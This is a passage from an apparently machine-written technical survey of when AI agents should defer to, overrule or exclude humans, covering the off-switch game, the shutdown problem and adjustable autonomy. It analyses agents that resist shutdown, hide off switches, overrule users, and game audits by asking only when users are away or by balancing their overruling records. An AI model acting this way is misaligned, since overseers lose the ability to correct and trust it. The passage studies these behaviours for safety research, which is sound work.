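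A more confident agent tolerates far fewer misleading answers. In an example that Neth adapts from Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, which gives a 90 per cent chance that she would want it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. Neth adds that for any error rate above zero, some agent is confident enough to act without asking.

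Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes the right outcome. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child cannot judge whether the car is doing it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that a robot following its own estimate of an imperfect human's preferences can serve her better than one that always obeys. Neth objects that the outcome now depends on the robot's prior, its belief before it gets any answer. The off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly, since the robot would defer anyway. If people sometimes err, designers have to specify the prior correctly instead, which may be just as hard.

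#### Deferring and merely listening

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. An agent that only wants information can hear "no" and go ahead anyway, but a robot that defers in the off-switch game gives up that option. If a user who errs 45 per cent of the time refuses the meeting, the assistant calculates that the meeting still has a 77 per cent chance of being good for her and is worth about 0.6 on average. Proposing the meeting is worth 1.7, because her refusal is binding. An assistant that could overrule her would accept the meeting either way and get 2, the same as if it had never asked.

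The rate of 0.43 is therefore also the point above which the assistant would still prefer to accept the meeting after hearing her refuse. Below that rate, her refusal convinces the assistant that the meeting is a bad idea. An agent that shares its user's payoff defers willingly only while her refusals would change its decision.

#### Errors of different kinds

A single error rate hides a difference between refusing too much and accepting too much. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that five numbers are enough to determine the robot's best move. These are the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. The shape of the robot's belief is otherwise irrelevant. (Their printed theorem contains a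 slip in its last term, which the accompanying proof corrects.)

If the user refuses a share f of good meetings and accepts a share g of bad ones, proposing is worth 8(1 − f) − 6g. Proposing is better than acting at once when 8f + 6g is less than 6. A user who accepts everything without looking has f = 0 and g = 1, so she provides no safeguard, and asking her is worth 2, the same as not asking. A user who never accepts a bad meeting but refuses more than three-quarters of the good ones gives the assistant a reason to avoid asking her. In this model, asking can make the assistant worse off only if the user refuses some good meetings.

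#### Uncertainty against confidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The human lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and β measures how unreliable she is. With β = 10, the user in the meeting example would refuse 27 per cent of the good meetings, which are worth 10, but accept only 5 per cent of the bad ones, which are worth −30. Proposing would be worth about 5.6.

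For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their Theorem 2 gives

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better for the human. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The formula takes what the robot gains because her choices follow her interests and subtracts what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

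The meeting example has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 16. If the distribution is a bell curve and the user almost never errs, the gain is 6.3 and the loss is 0.9, so Δ is about 5.4. If the mean rises to 20 and the standard deviation stays the same, the gain falls to 2.9, the loss rises to 2.1, and Δ is only 0.8. If she answers by tossing a coin, the gain disappears. Δ is then −1 for a mean of 2 and −10 for a mean of 20, so a more confident robot has much more reason to bypass her.

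Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers could make a robot defer by programming it to be extremely unsure. They simulated a robot that receives an imprecise reading of each customer's preferences. Making the robot doubt that reading more than it should strengthened its incentive to defer, but also made it less valuable to the customer because it became worse at choosing what to propose. Its value fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, which leaves designers little room to add doubt for the sake of safety.

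### The game as a handover rule

Wängberg and colleagues stress that the game covers any situation in which an agent can defer a decision to a human. That includes the decisions that Scerri and colleagues studied, and most terms in their handover formula have a direct counterpart in the game.

| Handover rule | Off-switch game |
|---|---|
| The agent decides at once (A) | The robot acts, or switches itself off |
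| The agent asks and waits (H) | The robot proposes and waits |
| Agent's decision quality, EQ_A | max{E[U], 0} |
| User's decision quality, EQ_H | E[π(U) · U] |
| Response probability, P(t) | An immediate, certain answer |
| Wait cost, W(t) | None |
| Coordination change (D) | None |
| Taking control back, as in H(5)A | No such move |

Δ is therefore EQ_H − EQ_A, which Scerri and colleagues compare with the cost of further waiting in Lemma 1. The game describes a handover in which waiting has no cost and the user always responds. It also explains why she decides better than the robot, since she knows her own preferences and the robot does not, whereas the handover model takes this difference from a designer's numerical estimate.

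A user's errors and her slowness reduce the value of asking in the same way, so the assistant can trade one off against the other. In the meeting example, a user who errs one time in ten has a decision quality of 6.6, so Δ is 4.6. If each minute of waiting reduces the value by 0.5, as it did for the earlier meeting, the assistant should ask her and wait only if she takes less than 9.2 minutes on average to answer.

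Acting alone means different things in the two literatures. A Friday proxy that decides for itself is using authority its designers gave it, whereas the robot in the off-switch game bypasses human oversight when it acts at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot disabling its off switch. *The Oversight Game* (2025) makes the connection between the literatures explicit with a model in which an AI system chooses between "play" and "ask". The model includes the off-switch game as a special case, where "play" means bypassing the switch and "ask" means deferring.

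The payoffs don't reflect this difference. If the user errs half the time, asking is worth 1 and acting alone is worth 2. An engineer choosing a handover strategy would see this as a reason to let the assistant decide, while someone worried about keeping control would see an incentive for the assistant to disable its switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that one could add a penalty for disabling the switch, but their model has none. The calculation doesn't determine who is entitled to decide, so that has to be added, either as a rule or as an extra term in the payoff.

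#### A cooperative model

The robot and the human share the same payoff, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that there is "no *inherent* misalignment" between them. The robot would therefore disable the switch only to protect the human from her own mistakes.

The game also contains the other three cooperative assumptions. The robot describes its proposal truthfully and, if the human approves, carries out only that action. Its payoff depends only on the outcome, so it has no stake in being the one who decides. Once it has deferred, the rules ensure that it is switched off if she says so, so it can resist only by never giving her the choice. The human also knows what the action is worth to her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the robot may know things that she doesn't, it sometimes avoids shutdown even though it shares her payoff and she is perfectly rational.

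Wängberg and colleagues keep the shared payoff in their version of the game, although they call it non-cooperative. They model a human who makes a mistake as a rational person whose utility function has the opposite sign for that one decision. This formally makes her and the robot opponents, because the robot is still pursuing her real interests, so the conflict in their model comes entirely from the human's errors. Reversing the sign lets them use standard game theory, but *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that a human who minimises her own utility is a counterintuitive model of irrationality.

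### Without a shared payoff

The assistant whose maker trained it to fill the calendar gains 5 whenever the meeting goes ahead, whether or not the meeting is good for its user, and nothing otherwise. If it accepts the invitation at once, it gets 5. If it proposes the meeting to a rational user, she refuses one time in five, so it expects 0.8 × 5 = 4. It will therefore accept without asking, and she gets 2 instead of the 8 she would have got if asked.

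Her reliability determined whether the assistant should ask her when they shared the payoff, but it no longer gives the assistant a reason to ask. If she errs at rate e, she accepts with probability 0.8 − 0.6e, so the assistant expects 4 − 3e from asking, which is always less than the 5 it gets by acting without asking. The assistant would be indifferent only if it knew she would accept everything.

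The general condition follows from the formula for Δ. Let V be the agent's own payoff if the action goes ahead, with 0 if the human stops it, and suppose that the agent expects to gain from acting, so that E[V] is above zero. Acting gives it V in every case. Deferring gives it V only in the cases that she allows. The difference is what it expects from the cases that she would stop:

value of deferring − value of acting = −E[V · (1 − π)]

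An agent that expects to gain from acting therefore defers willingly only if, by its own payoff, it expects to lose or break even by acting in the cases where the human would stop it. The assistant that shares its user's payoff expects to lose 30 in those cases if she is rational, so it defers. If she errs 45 per cent of the time, it expects to gain about 0.6 in those cases, so it does not defer. The assistant that fills the calendar gains 5 from acting in every case, including those the user would stop, so it does not defer either.

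If being stopped leads to an outcome whose value isn't zero, the agent compares acting with that outcome instead. According to *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, an AI system will by default try to prevent humans from pressing the shutdown button whenever it expects what they do afterwards to score lower, by its own utility function, than what it would do if it kept running.

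#### Agreement where it counts

An assistant can have an incentive to defer to its user even when their payoffs differ. Suppose the assistant receives its user's payoff plus 5 for every meeting on the calendar. It would expect 7 from accepting a meeting at once and 12 from asking first, because a bad meeting would still give it a payoff of −25 and asking lets the user decline it. A large enough difference in payoffs could remove this incentive.

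An agent with no concern for its user can also meet the condition. Suppose the assistant's maker credits it with 5 for every meeting she attends and deducts 10 for every one she skips, and she would skip exactly the meetings she would have refused. Accepting everything is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, and asking first is worth 4, so the assistant asks. An employer might use pay to direct an employee in the same way. This scheme works only while attendance remains a good sign of what she wanted. An assistant that could pressure her into attending, or alter the attendance record, would gain from the refused meetings again and stop asking.

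#### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent should be uncertain about its objective. The condition shows that this uncertainty gives the agent a reason to ask only if its payoff is related to what the user would accept. Suppose the assistant that fills the calendar doesn't know how its maker will score the meeting. It is equally likely to receive 15 or lose 5, regardless of whether the meeting suits the user. Its average payoff is then 5 whether she would accept the meeting or refuse it. Asking her is still worth 4 and accepting at once is still worth 5, just as when the assistant was certain of its payoff.

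This assistant has a reason to consult its maker, who knows the scoring, but the user's refusal gives it no information about that scoring. Arbital similarly concludes that an AI system has no incentive to defer to people if its moral uncertainty is unconnected to human behaviour. An agent will defer to a particular person only if it is uncertain about something that the person's decisions reveal.

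#### Certain agents that still accept correction

An agent may also have reason to accept intervention when it is certain of its goal. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent will count human intervention as a loss unless it expects the intervention to correct something. The correction may be informational, when the agent learns what its goal is or how well it is pursuing it, or causal, when the human catches an error the agent would otherwise have made. The assistant that fills the calendar is certain of its goal, but if it sometimes books two meetings in the same hour and loses both, it may still prefer that a user check its bookings for clashes.

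Under the condition, such clashes are cases where the human would stop an action that would have left the agent worse off. But this protection lasts only as long as the agent makes mistakes that she can catch. As it becomes more competent, more of her refusals will be due to its goal rather than its errors. Clark describes the claim as almost true by definition once its conditions are stated, and says that people disagree about how common agents with such settled goals are. The claim is useful for sorting incentives, but it is not evidence of how any existing system behaves.

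### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem without assuming a shared payoff. In their model, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which they did and acts again. The programmers have given the agent a utility function, U_N, as a first attempt at describing what they want. Soares and colleagues call this function "potentially flawed, and therefore untrusted". A second function, U_S, rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues were looking for a utility function that combines the two.

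The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The agent will then shut down on command, since only shutting down gives it any utility once the button is pressed. But it can also affect whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from continuing its work and c from shutting down, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. Hiding the button would reduce that chance to 10%, but would also lower the value of its work from 10 to 9. Hiding the button is then worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, and leaving it alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, so the agent does better by hiding it whenever c is below 7.75.

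Raising the reward for shutdown creates the opposite incentive. If the agent could, with the same effort, provoke the programmers into pressing the button nine times in ten, it would do so whenever c was above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form. They warn that an agent that is rewarded too much for shutdown and can't press the button itself might deliberately cause harm so that somebody else would press it.

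In this example, a reward between 7.75 and 10.25 prevents both kinds of manipulation. The range narrows as manipulation takes less effort, and if it takes none, only a reward of exactly 10 works. Utility indifference aims to keep the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent as circumstances change, but Soares and colleagues find it incomplete. At best, such an agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approach, a robot that treats the button as evidence about its goal prefers to leave it working, which they present as the main advantage.

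#### Whose mistake the button corrects

The two models differ in which mistakes the button is meant to correct. In the off-switch game, the robot may have a poor estimate of U, but it is right that it should maximise U and right about how the human's choices relate to U. When she stops it, she corrects an error that it already knew it might be making. In the shutdown problem, the programmers press the button because U_N itself is wrong. The agent judges their decision by U_N, and by that standard it usually expects to do well in exactly the cases where they want to stop it, so the condition for willing deference fails from the start.

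Soares and colleagues had anticipated the proposal that an agent should be uncertain about its utility function. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them, assuming that they can always correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to study people closely, and it might investigate whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction. But it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because they would be objecting to how its goal is defined, and it has no doubt about that definition.

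Carey constructed a case in which one wrong sign has this effect. A machine can take a safe route worth 1 to the human, or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. One time in ten, a programming error replaces the minus sign with a plus. If θ is 1, the risky route is worth −50 to the human, but the faulty machine values it at 54. She orders the machine to shut down, which is worth 0, but it carries on. Telling it more about θ makes no difference, because it values the risky route above the safe one whether θ is 0 or 1.

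The error coincides with θ = 1 in only 5 per cent of cases, but this lowers the human's result by 2.5 on average, enough to make her expected result negative whatever orders she gives. A shutdown button is meant to protect against such errors, but Carey concludes that the theorems about the off-switch game hold only if the machine's reward function and prior are free of them.

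## When an agent may take control back or overrule its human

Suppose the calendar assistant would keep a meeting that its user might cancel. It could keep the meeting in three ways, all of which leave the calendar the same. It could ask her and go ahead after five minutes without a reply, which contradicts nothing she has said. It could ask her, read "cancel it" and keep the meeting anyway. This overrules her decision and breaks the assumption that the agent complies once control has passed to her. Or it could exclude her by making sure she never sees the question, which leaves no decision to comply with.

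Neither the adjustable autonomy literature nor the off-switch literature consistently distinguishes taking control back from overruling the human. Scerri and colleagues' definition generally does not restrict when, how often or for how long an agent may transfer control, and the agent can usually transfer it to itself. The definition therefore covers an agent that takes over when the user doesn't respond, as well as one that makes a decision the user never hears about. In the off-switch game, acting immediately represents any way of keeping the human out of the decision, and a robot that has deferred to her cannot then overrule her.

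### Deciding after silence

A cooperative agent can ask its user more often if it may take the decision back. Otherwise it must either decide alone or risk waiting indefinitely, as the first Fridays did. The user may also be silent for reasons unrelated to the decision. Scerri and colleagues mention a temporary communication failure, and a user whose phone has no signal has not chosen to keep five people waiting. If she is available, she still has the chance to answer before the agent takes the decision back.

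The same arrangement also benefits an agent that scores higher when its user doesn't answer. Take the assistant whose maker credits it with 5 for every meeting on the calendar, and suppose the company now requires it to ask before accepting an invitation and to wait five minutes for a reply. As before, the user would refuse one invitation in five. When she is at her desk and replies after five minutes on average, the assistant has a 63 per cent chance of hearing from her in time, so it expects 5 × (1 − 0.63 × 0.2), or about 4.4. When she is away and takes an hour on average, the decision returns to the assistant about 92 per cent of the time, and it expects about 4.9. Accepting without asking would give it 5, so it can avoid most of the loss from the rule by asking only when she is away.

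The user does much worse if the assistant asks while she is away. Ignoring any loss from waiting, an invitation is worth 8 to her on average if she checks it and 2 if the assistant accepts it alone. Her expected value is therefore about 5.8 if the assistant asks while she is at her desk, and 2.5 if it asks while she is away. In both cases, the company will see from its records that the assistant asked and waited every time.

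Lemma 1 doesn't prevent this, because it compares the loss from further waiting with the value of the user's better judgement at a given moment, and a strategic agent can influence when that moment comes. In the earlier example, waiting for a user at her desk is worthwhile on an ordinary afternoon but not once colleagues have gathered. Suppose the assistant learns of a problem at noon but does nothing until two o'clock, when everyone is in the room. By then it is right to decide without her. An auditor who checks only the takeover will find it correct, so the audit also has to cover what the assistant did in the two hours before.

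Asking when the user is unlikely to reply is some evidence that an agent isn't cooperative, since a cooperative agent gains nothing by it. If a cooperative agent knew that the user would be away for the next hour, it would decide alone instead of waiting for a reply. A long delay between when a decision arises and when the agent asks about it is therefore worth investigating, as is a low reply rate. Neither proves much about a single question, because a cooperative agent often doesn't know whether its user is available.

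Designers can also make the agent do nothing when the user does not answer. If the user ignored Horvitz's LookOut, it withdrew and left her calendar as it was. Under this default, an assistant that needs her approval to accept an invitation gains nothing by asking while she is out. But if it asks whether to cancel an existing meeting and she does not answer, the meeting stays, which is what this assistant's maker rewards. The default protects her only when doing nothing leads to an outcome the agent does not favour. In a team, doing nothing can also be the worst choice, which is why Scerri and colleagues let agents take over.

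### When human input makes a team worse

Some people made their teams perform worse, which gave researchers on adjustable autonomy a practical reason to question human decisions. In *The Future of Disaster Response* (2005), Schurr, Marecki and colleagues tested DEFACTO, a prototype in which an incident commander and a team of software proxies send fire engines to burning buildings in a simulated city. Three volunteers each ran the simulation with 4, 6 and 10 engines. In some runs the volunteer made all the assignments, and in others only those the agents had failed to make.

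With four engines, the teams saved more buildings with human help than without it. For two of the three volunteers, the agents alone with ten engines saved more buildings than any arrangement that included the human. Two volunteers also did worse with six engines than with four when they shared the work with the agents, although the agents alone improved with each increase in engines.

In their model, Schurr and colleagues attribute the human's declining value to workload. A person can direct only a limited number of engines and takes longer than the agents to start. They don't explain the drop at six engines. The study tested only three people in a simulator and averaged only three runs per result, but that is enough to cast doubt on an earlier conclusion that human involvement always helps such teams. The results are not evidence that agents should disobey, because a commander with too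 many engines to direct can be given fewer decisions, and the agents can still carry out the ones she makes.

*Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues, 2006) considers what guarantees agents should offer when they work in teams with humans. It starts from Isaac Asimov's first two laws of robotics. The first says a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The second says it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. The paper identifies three difficulties in applying these laws. First, Asimov wrote them for one robot dealing with one person, but these agents work in teams. Second, programmers need a concrete definition of harm. Third, both agents and humans have imperfect information, so an agent may not know whether following an order would cause harm.

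Schurr and colleagues concentrate on the last difficulty. They argue that agents must detect and overcome such uncertainty while obeying the laws, and they apply the laws in two domains, specifying them differently in each. This gives an agent in doubt a reason to find out more before it refuses an order, but it doesn't settle who judges whether the order is harmful. If the agent does, a misaligned one can refuse any order it dislikes by classing it as harmful.

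#### Objecting before a deadline

In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) include disagreement between humans and agents in their model of handing over control. They write that earlier planning methods assumed human decisions were infallible. In their model, a human decision is inconsistent if the agents believe it will substantially reduce the team's reward. If the agents lack the information to object, the decision counts as consistent. When a decision is inconsistent, the agents can either carry it out or try to resolve the disagreement, which takes an uncertain amount of time.

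The best choice depends on how much time remains before the deadline, so it is calculated using a form of Markov decision process that treats time as continuous. In one example, resolving a disagreement takes 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. A human who has control should keep it until 3.6 seconds remain. Control should then pass to the agents, whose decisions are faster but worse on average. If the agents have made a decision and the human disagrees, the team should try to resolve the disagreement only if at least 14.8 seconds remain.

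Schurr and colleagues then tested the approach in DEFACTO with six agents and a simulated human who had just made a decision that the agents disputed. The fires would spread out of control in 8.7 seconds, and the researchers assumed that the agents' objection was useful half the time. Over 50 runs, RIAACT saved more buildings on average than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision. This advantage shrank as resolving the disagreement took longer. When it took 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the disagreement was almost always resolved within 8.7 seconds. The advantage was still statistically significant when resolving it took 12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2, which meant finishing within 8.7 seconds in only about 5 per cent of cases.

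The printed rewards appear to contain a mistake. A human decision is worth 6 if the agents agree with it and 7.5 if they object, which would make resolving the objection pointless and contradicts the paper's statement that resolution leads to higher rewards.

In RIAACT, the agents take over if the human has not decided shortly before the deadline. If she has decided and there is no time for a discussion, they carry out her decision even when they think it is wrong. Outright rejection of her decision appears only as a comparison. The results therefore support letting agents object, at least when half of their objections are useful, but not letting them overrule her.

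The method still depends on the agents' cooperation. They decide what counts as inconsistent, and the paper doesn't specify how to resolve a disagreement, so a strategic agent could keep arguing until the human gives in. It could also wait to bring up a decision until only three seconds are left, when the policy would give it control.

### The case for disobedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?*, by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, makes a stronger case. In its model, a human orders an action at each step and a robot chooses whether to carry it out. As in the off-switch game, they share a payoff that only the human knows exactly, and she makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The robot infers what she values from her orders.

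Suppose the assistant's user either wants her Friday afternoons free or wants them filled, and the assistant at first thinks both equally likely. She gives the wrong order one time in ten. She has declined four Friday meetings and now tells the assistant to accept a fifth. If she wants the time free, the probability of these five decisions is 0.9⁴ × 0.1. If she wants it filled, the probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.9, which is 729 times smaller. The assistant can be about 99.9 per cent sure that the latest order is a slip. If it obeys, she loses an afternoon she almost certainly wanted free.

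Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the extra reward it expects to earn compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys can never decide better than the human. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot's autonomy advantage is never negative, and that such a robot always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns, it eventually follows the human's orders only when they are right.

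The worse the human's decisions are, the larger the advantage the robot eventually gains over an obedient one, although it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence. The people who make the most mistakes therefore lose the most from strict obedience in the long run. In this model, the robot takes every order into account, including the ones it doesn't follow, and disobeys only for the human's benefit.

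### What the agent has to get right

The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the human. Suppose the user's fifth Friday meeting is with her daughter's teacher, but the assistant's model records a meeting's day and time and not who it is with. The user's order is right, but the assistant is still 99.9 per cent sure that it is a slip, and observing more Fridays would only make it more confident.

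In simulations of this problem by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still gained something from their autonomy. In the extreme case, a robot will never follow an order, even the human's first, if none of the preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice.

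Milli and colleagues offer two partial remedies. A robot can act on whichever preferences best fit the orders so far, without any prior belief about those preferences. It will then obey the first order whenever any other robot that infers preferences would. It can also check itself by obeying the first ten orders and calculating how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would have followed far fewer than ten, its model of the human's preferences is probably missing features, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

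Carey shows how a faulty robot could pass the check. Suppose one of two actions is better, but the robot cannot tell them apart, and the human always orders the better one. The robot will believe that it has predicted every order correctly. Once the trial is over, it may carry out the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot would then permanently ignore orders to shut down.

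#### Being right when the human disagrees

An agent also has to know how reliable it is in the cases where it would overrule its user, which can be much less than its overall accuracy. Suppose an assistant and its user are each right nine times in ten about whether to keep a meeting, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and it is equally likely to be either. If wrongly overruling her does three times as much harm as rightly overruling her does good, the assistant should overrule her only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of being right in that disagreement. It would have to be right in more than 96 per cent of all decisions to reach that threshold.

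The answer also depends on how often she errs. If she is wrong only one time in a hundred, the assistant that is right nine times in ten is right in only 8 per cent of their disagreements. An assistant that overestimates her error rate will therefore overrule her when it should not, and its calculation will seem to support doing so. Milli and colleagues' optimal robot is sensitive to this mistake, but the robot that simply looks for the best-fitting preferences is not, as long as the human's errors follow the pattern in their model. They count this as an argument for using the second robot.

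Finally, the agent has to be right about what it should maximise. The machine with the wrong sign in its reward function was wrong about this, and Carey points out that such an error also removes the guarantee in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. Judged by its own reward function, the machine has as good a case for overruling its human as the assistant had on Friday afternoon.

### Shutting the human out

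An agent that can overrule its user has little reason to prevent her from giving input, because the only drawbacks are the time and trouble of asking. These may be considerable in a fast-moving fire, so Schurr and colleagues allowed DEFACTO's agents to exclude humans from decisions in extreme circumstances.

The incentive changes when Carey gives the machine with the possible sign error a fixed rule to shut down when told to. The human can then order the safe route and shut the machine down if it takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one. Since one machine in ten is faulty, she expects 0.9 instead of a loss.

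Carey then added a path around the point where the human can order a shutdown. The faulty machine takes this path because it would obey a shutdown order at that point, and the human's expected result is negative again. A ban on overruling can thus lead a misaligned agent to exclude its human instead. As the off-switch game showed, it can have the same effect on an agent that shares its user's payoff if the user errs often enough.

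Changing the machine's rewards did not reliably solve the problem, much as Soares and colleagues had found. A large reward for shutting down led working machines to shut down too. A simple form of utility indifference worked if the detour was slightly worse for the machine than the direct path, but failed if it was slightly better, for example because the machine could reuse the button's hardware. Carey prefers a small, separate shutdown module with code that programmers could verify. It would work despite large errors elsewhere, and the machine would have some incentive to keep it.

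Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a toddler in a self-driving car is a persuasive case for excluding a human. Milli and colleagues use a similar example, in which a car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. A manufacturer or a parent can decide in advance that small children may not take control, and anyone can check whether the passenger is a small child, so neither example requires anyone to rely on the car's assessment of its passenger.

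Incident commanders are harder to classify, but Schurr and colleagues suggest measuring how well a commander does with about four engines, comparing that with the agents' own performance, and using the result to choose an arrangement for larger teams. The people responsible for the system could run that test themselves, but they would have no comparable way to check an agent that excludes a competent adult because it has privately concluded that she will choose badly.

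### What an observer can tell from an overruling

If an assistant keeps a meeting after its user has told it to cancel, it will probably say that she overlooked something. An assistant that shares her goals would give that explanation, but so might one that is trying to fill her calendar. The outcome seldom shows whether keeping the meeting was right, because nobody finds out how the afternoon would have gone without it. Even if she later says she is glad she went, she may just be making the best of it.

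An observer can learn more from repeated overrulings than from a single one. An assistant that corrects random slips should sometimes keep meetings that its user told it to cancel and sometimes cancel meetings that she told it to keep. If the two were equally likely, five overrulings in a row would all keep meetings only about 3 per cent of the time. But some people do cancel too much, which would also produce a one-sided record, and a strategic assistant could cancel a few unimportant meetings to balance its record. The most important decisions may also be too rare to form a pattern.

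Even if most agents are well aligned, the misaligned ones may account for a large share of overrulings. Suppose one assistant in a hundred is a calendar-filler that overrules every refusal, and refusals make up a fifth of its user's decisions. The other 99 overrule only obvious slips, which occur in one decision in 500. If each assistant handles 100 decisions, the calendar-filler overrules 20 and the others together overrule about 20. An observer who knows only that an assistant has overruled its user should therefore think there is about a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

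That alone does not justify a ban, since overruling a user can correct a real mistake. In the invitation example, a user who gives the wrong order one time in ten gets 6.6 on average from an assistant that always obeys. She would get 8 from one that caught every mistake, and 2 from one that accepted every invitation regardless of her orders. Letting the assistant overrule her therefore raises her average if the chance that it is misaligned is below about 23 per cent. If an aligned assistant catches only one mistake in ten, the limit drops to about 3 per cent, even if it never overrules a correct order.

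An assistant that may object but must then obey her could provide part of the benefit. If its objections led her to correct half of her slips without changing her correct answers, she would get 7.3. A misaligned assistant could also object, and its effect on her would depend on how often it talked her out of a correct decision.

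## How much divergence in goals the guarantees survive

Most results that favour letting an agent take control, object or disobey assume that its payoff matches its user's exactly. A trained system is unlikely to match anyone's payoff exactly, so it matters how quickly the guarantees weaken as the payoffs diverge.

### A private benefit from deciding

Suppose the assistant values every outcome as its user does, but also receives a private benefit b whenever it makes the decision itself, perhaps because its training rewarded finishing tasks without help. When the user is at her desk, asking her is worth 7.5 and deciding alone is worth 6, so the assistant stops asking once b exceeds 1.5.

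The user loses 1.5 on that decision, which is less than b. The loss from a skipped question is always less than b, because the assistant skips a question only if the user's loss is smaller than its own benefit, so it still asks when the stakes are high enough. If a wrong cancellation loses 40 instead of 10, deciding alone is worth 0, and even an assistant with a private benefit of 5 will ask.

But small losses add up. Suppose the assistant faces 1,000 decisions a year, b is 0.5, and asking would be worth 0.4 to the user each time. The assistant never asks, and she loses 400 over the year. If the value of asking instead varies, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the assistant skips one question in 20. She then loses an average of 0.25 on each skipped question, or 12.5 over the year. Doubling b to 1 doubles both the number of skipped questions and the average loss from each,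 so her yearly loss rises to 50. Once b reaches 10, the assistant never asks and she loses 5,000, so the limit of b per decision still holds but no longer protects her.

The assistant's private benefit also adds up over many decisions, so a benefit too small to stop it asking about a meeting can still make it resist being switched off. Suppose a replacement would be worth 400 more to the user over the next year. If the present assistant expects to make 1,000 routine decisions alone in that time, at a private benefit of 0.5 each, it gains 500 by staying. It will therefore try to prevent the replacement, even though it gives full weight to the 400 she would gain.

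Designers who don't know b can learn something about it from the assistant's questions. If the assistant asks a question worth 1.5 to the user, b is probably below 1.5 for decisions of that kind. This inference fails if the assistant asks in order to earn trust, and questions about meetings reveal little about what it would gain by avoiding replacement. Rare assistants with a large b can also account for most of the expected loss. If b is 0.5 for 99 assistants out of 100 and above 10 for the other, that one assistant accounts for about four-fifths of the expected loss in the example with varied decisions.

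The limit also depends on the assistant's estimates. Suppose b is 2 and the assistant believes it is right about meetings four times in five, but is actually right three times in five. Its true decision quality is 2, not 6, so the user loses 5.5 when the assistant skips the question.

### The margin in the off-switch game

In the off-switch game, a robot still defers if its private benefit is no larger than Δ, the value of proposing an action minus the value of the robot's best alternative. For the invitation that would be worth 10 or −30 to the user, Δ is 6 if she never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, but their proof doesn't establish how large it is. The assistant that saw only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bad outcome had a Δ of 0.03, so almost any private benefit would stop it from asking.

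The user's mistakes use up the same margin, leaving only 0.4 when she errs four times in ten.

Neth objects to the guarantee on the grounds that an agent might not value learning or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Neither objection depends on a divergence in payoffs, and either problem can shrink the advantage of asking before any private benefit is counted. In the hotel example, a booking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth only 0.5 more to Rob than booking at once. If one per cent of her answers mislead him, the difference falls to 0.09.

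When the margin is this small, Alice has little to lose if Rob is right that the value of the booking lies between −10 and 90. But if the correct range is −90 to 10, booking without asking loses her 40 on average, while asking would gain her 0.5. A very small private benefit can therefore lead to great harm if the agent is confident and wrong, and the deference guarantee was supposed to protect people from such an agent.

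### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford University, extends the analysis from one decision to a long series. At each step, a finished AI system that nobody will retrain proposes an action. An agent in a control layer around the system chooses "play" or "ask", and at the same time a human chooses "trust" or "oversee".

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
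|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human may approve it, replace it or shut the system down |

The human cannot intervene when the agent plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and to isolate the agent's own reasons for asking.

#### The potential-game condition

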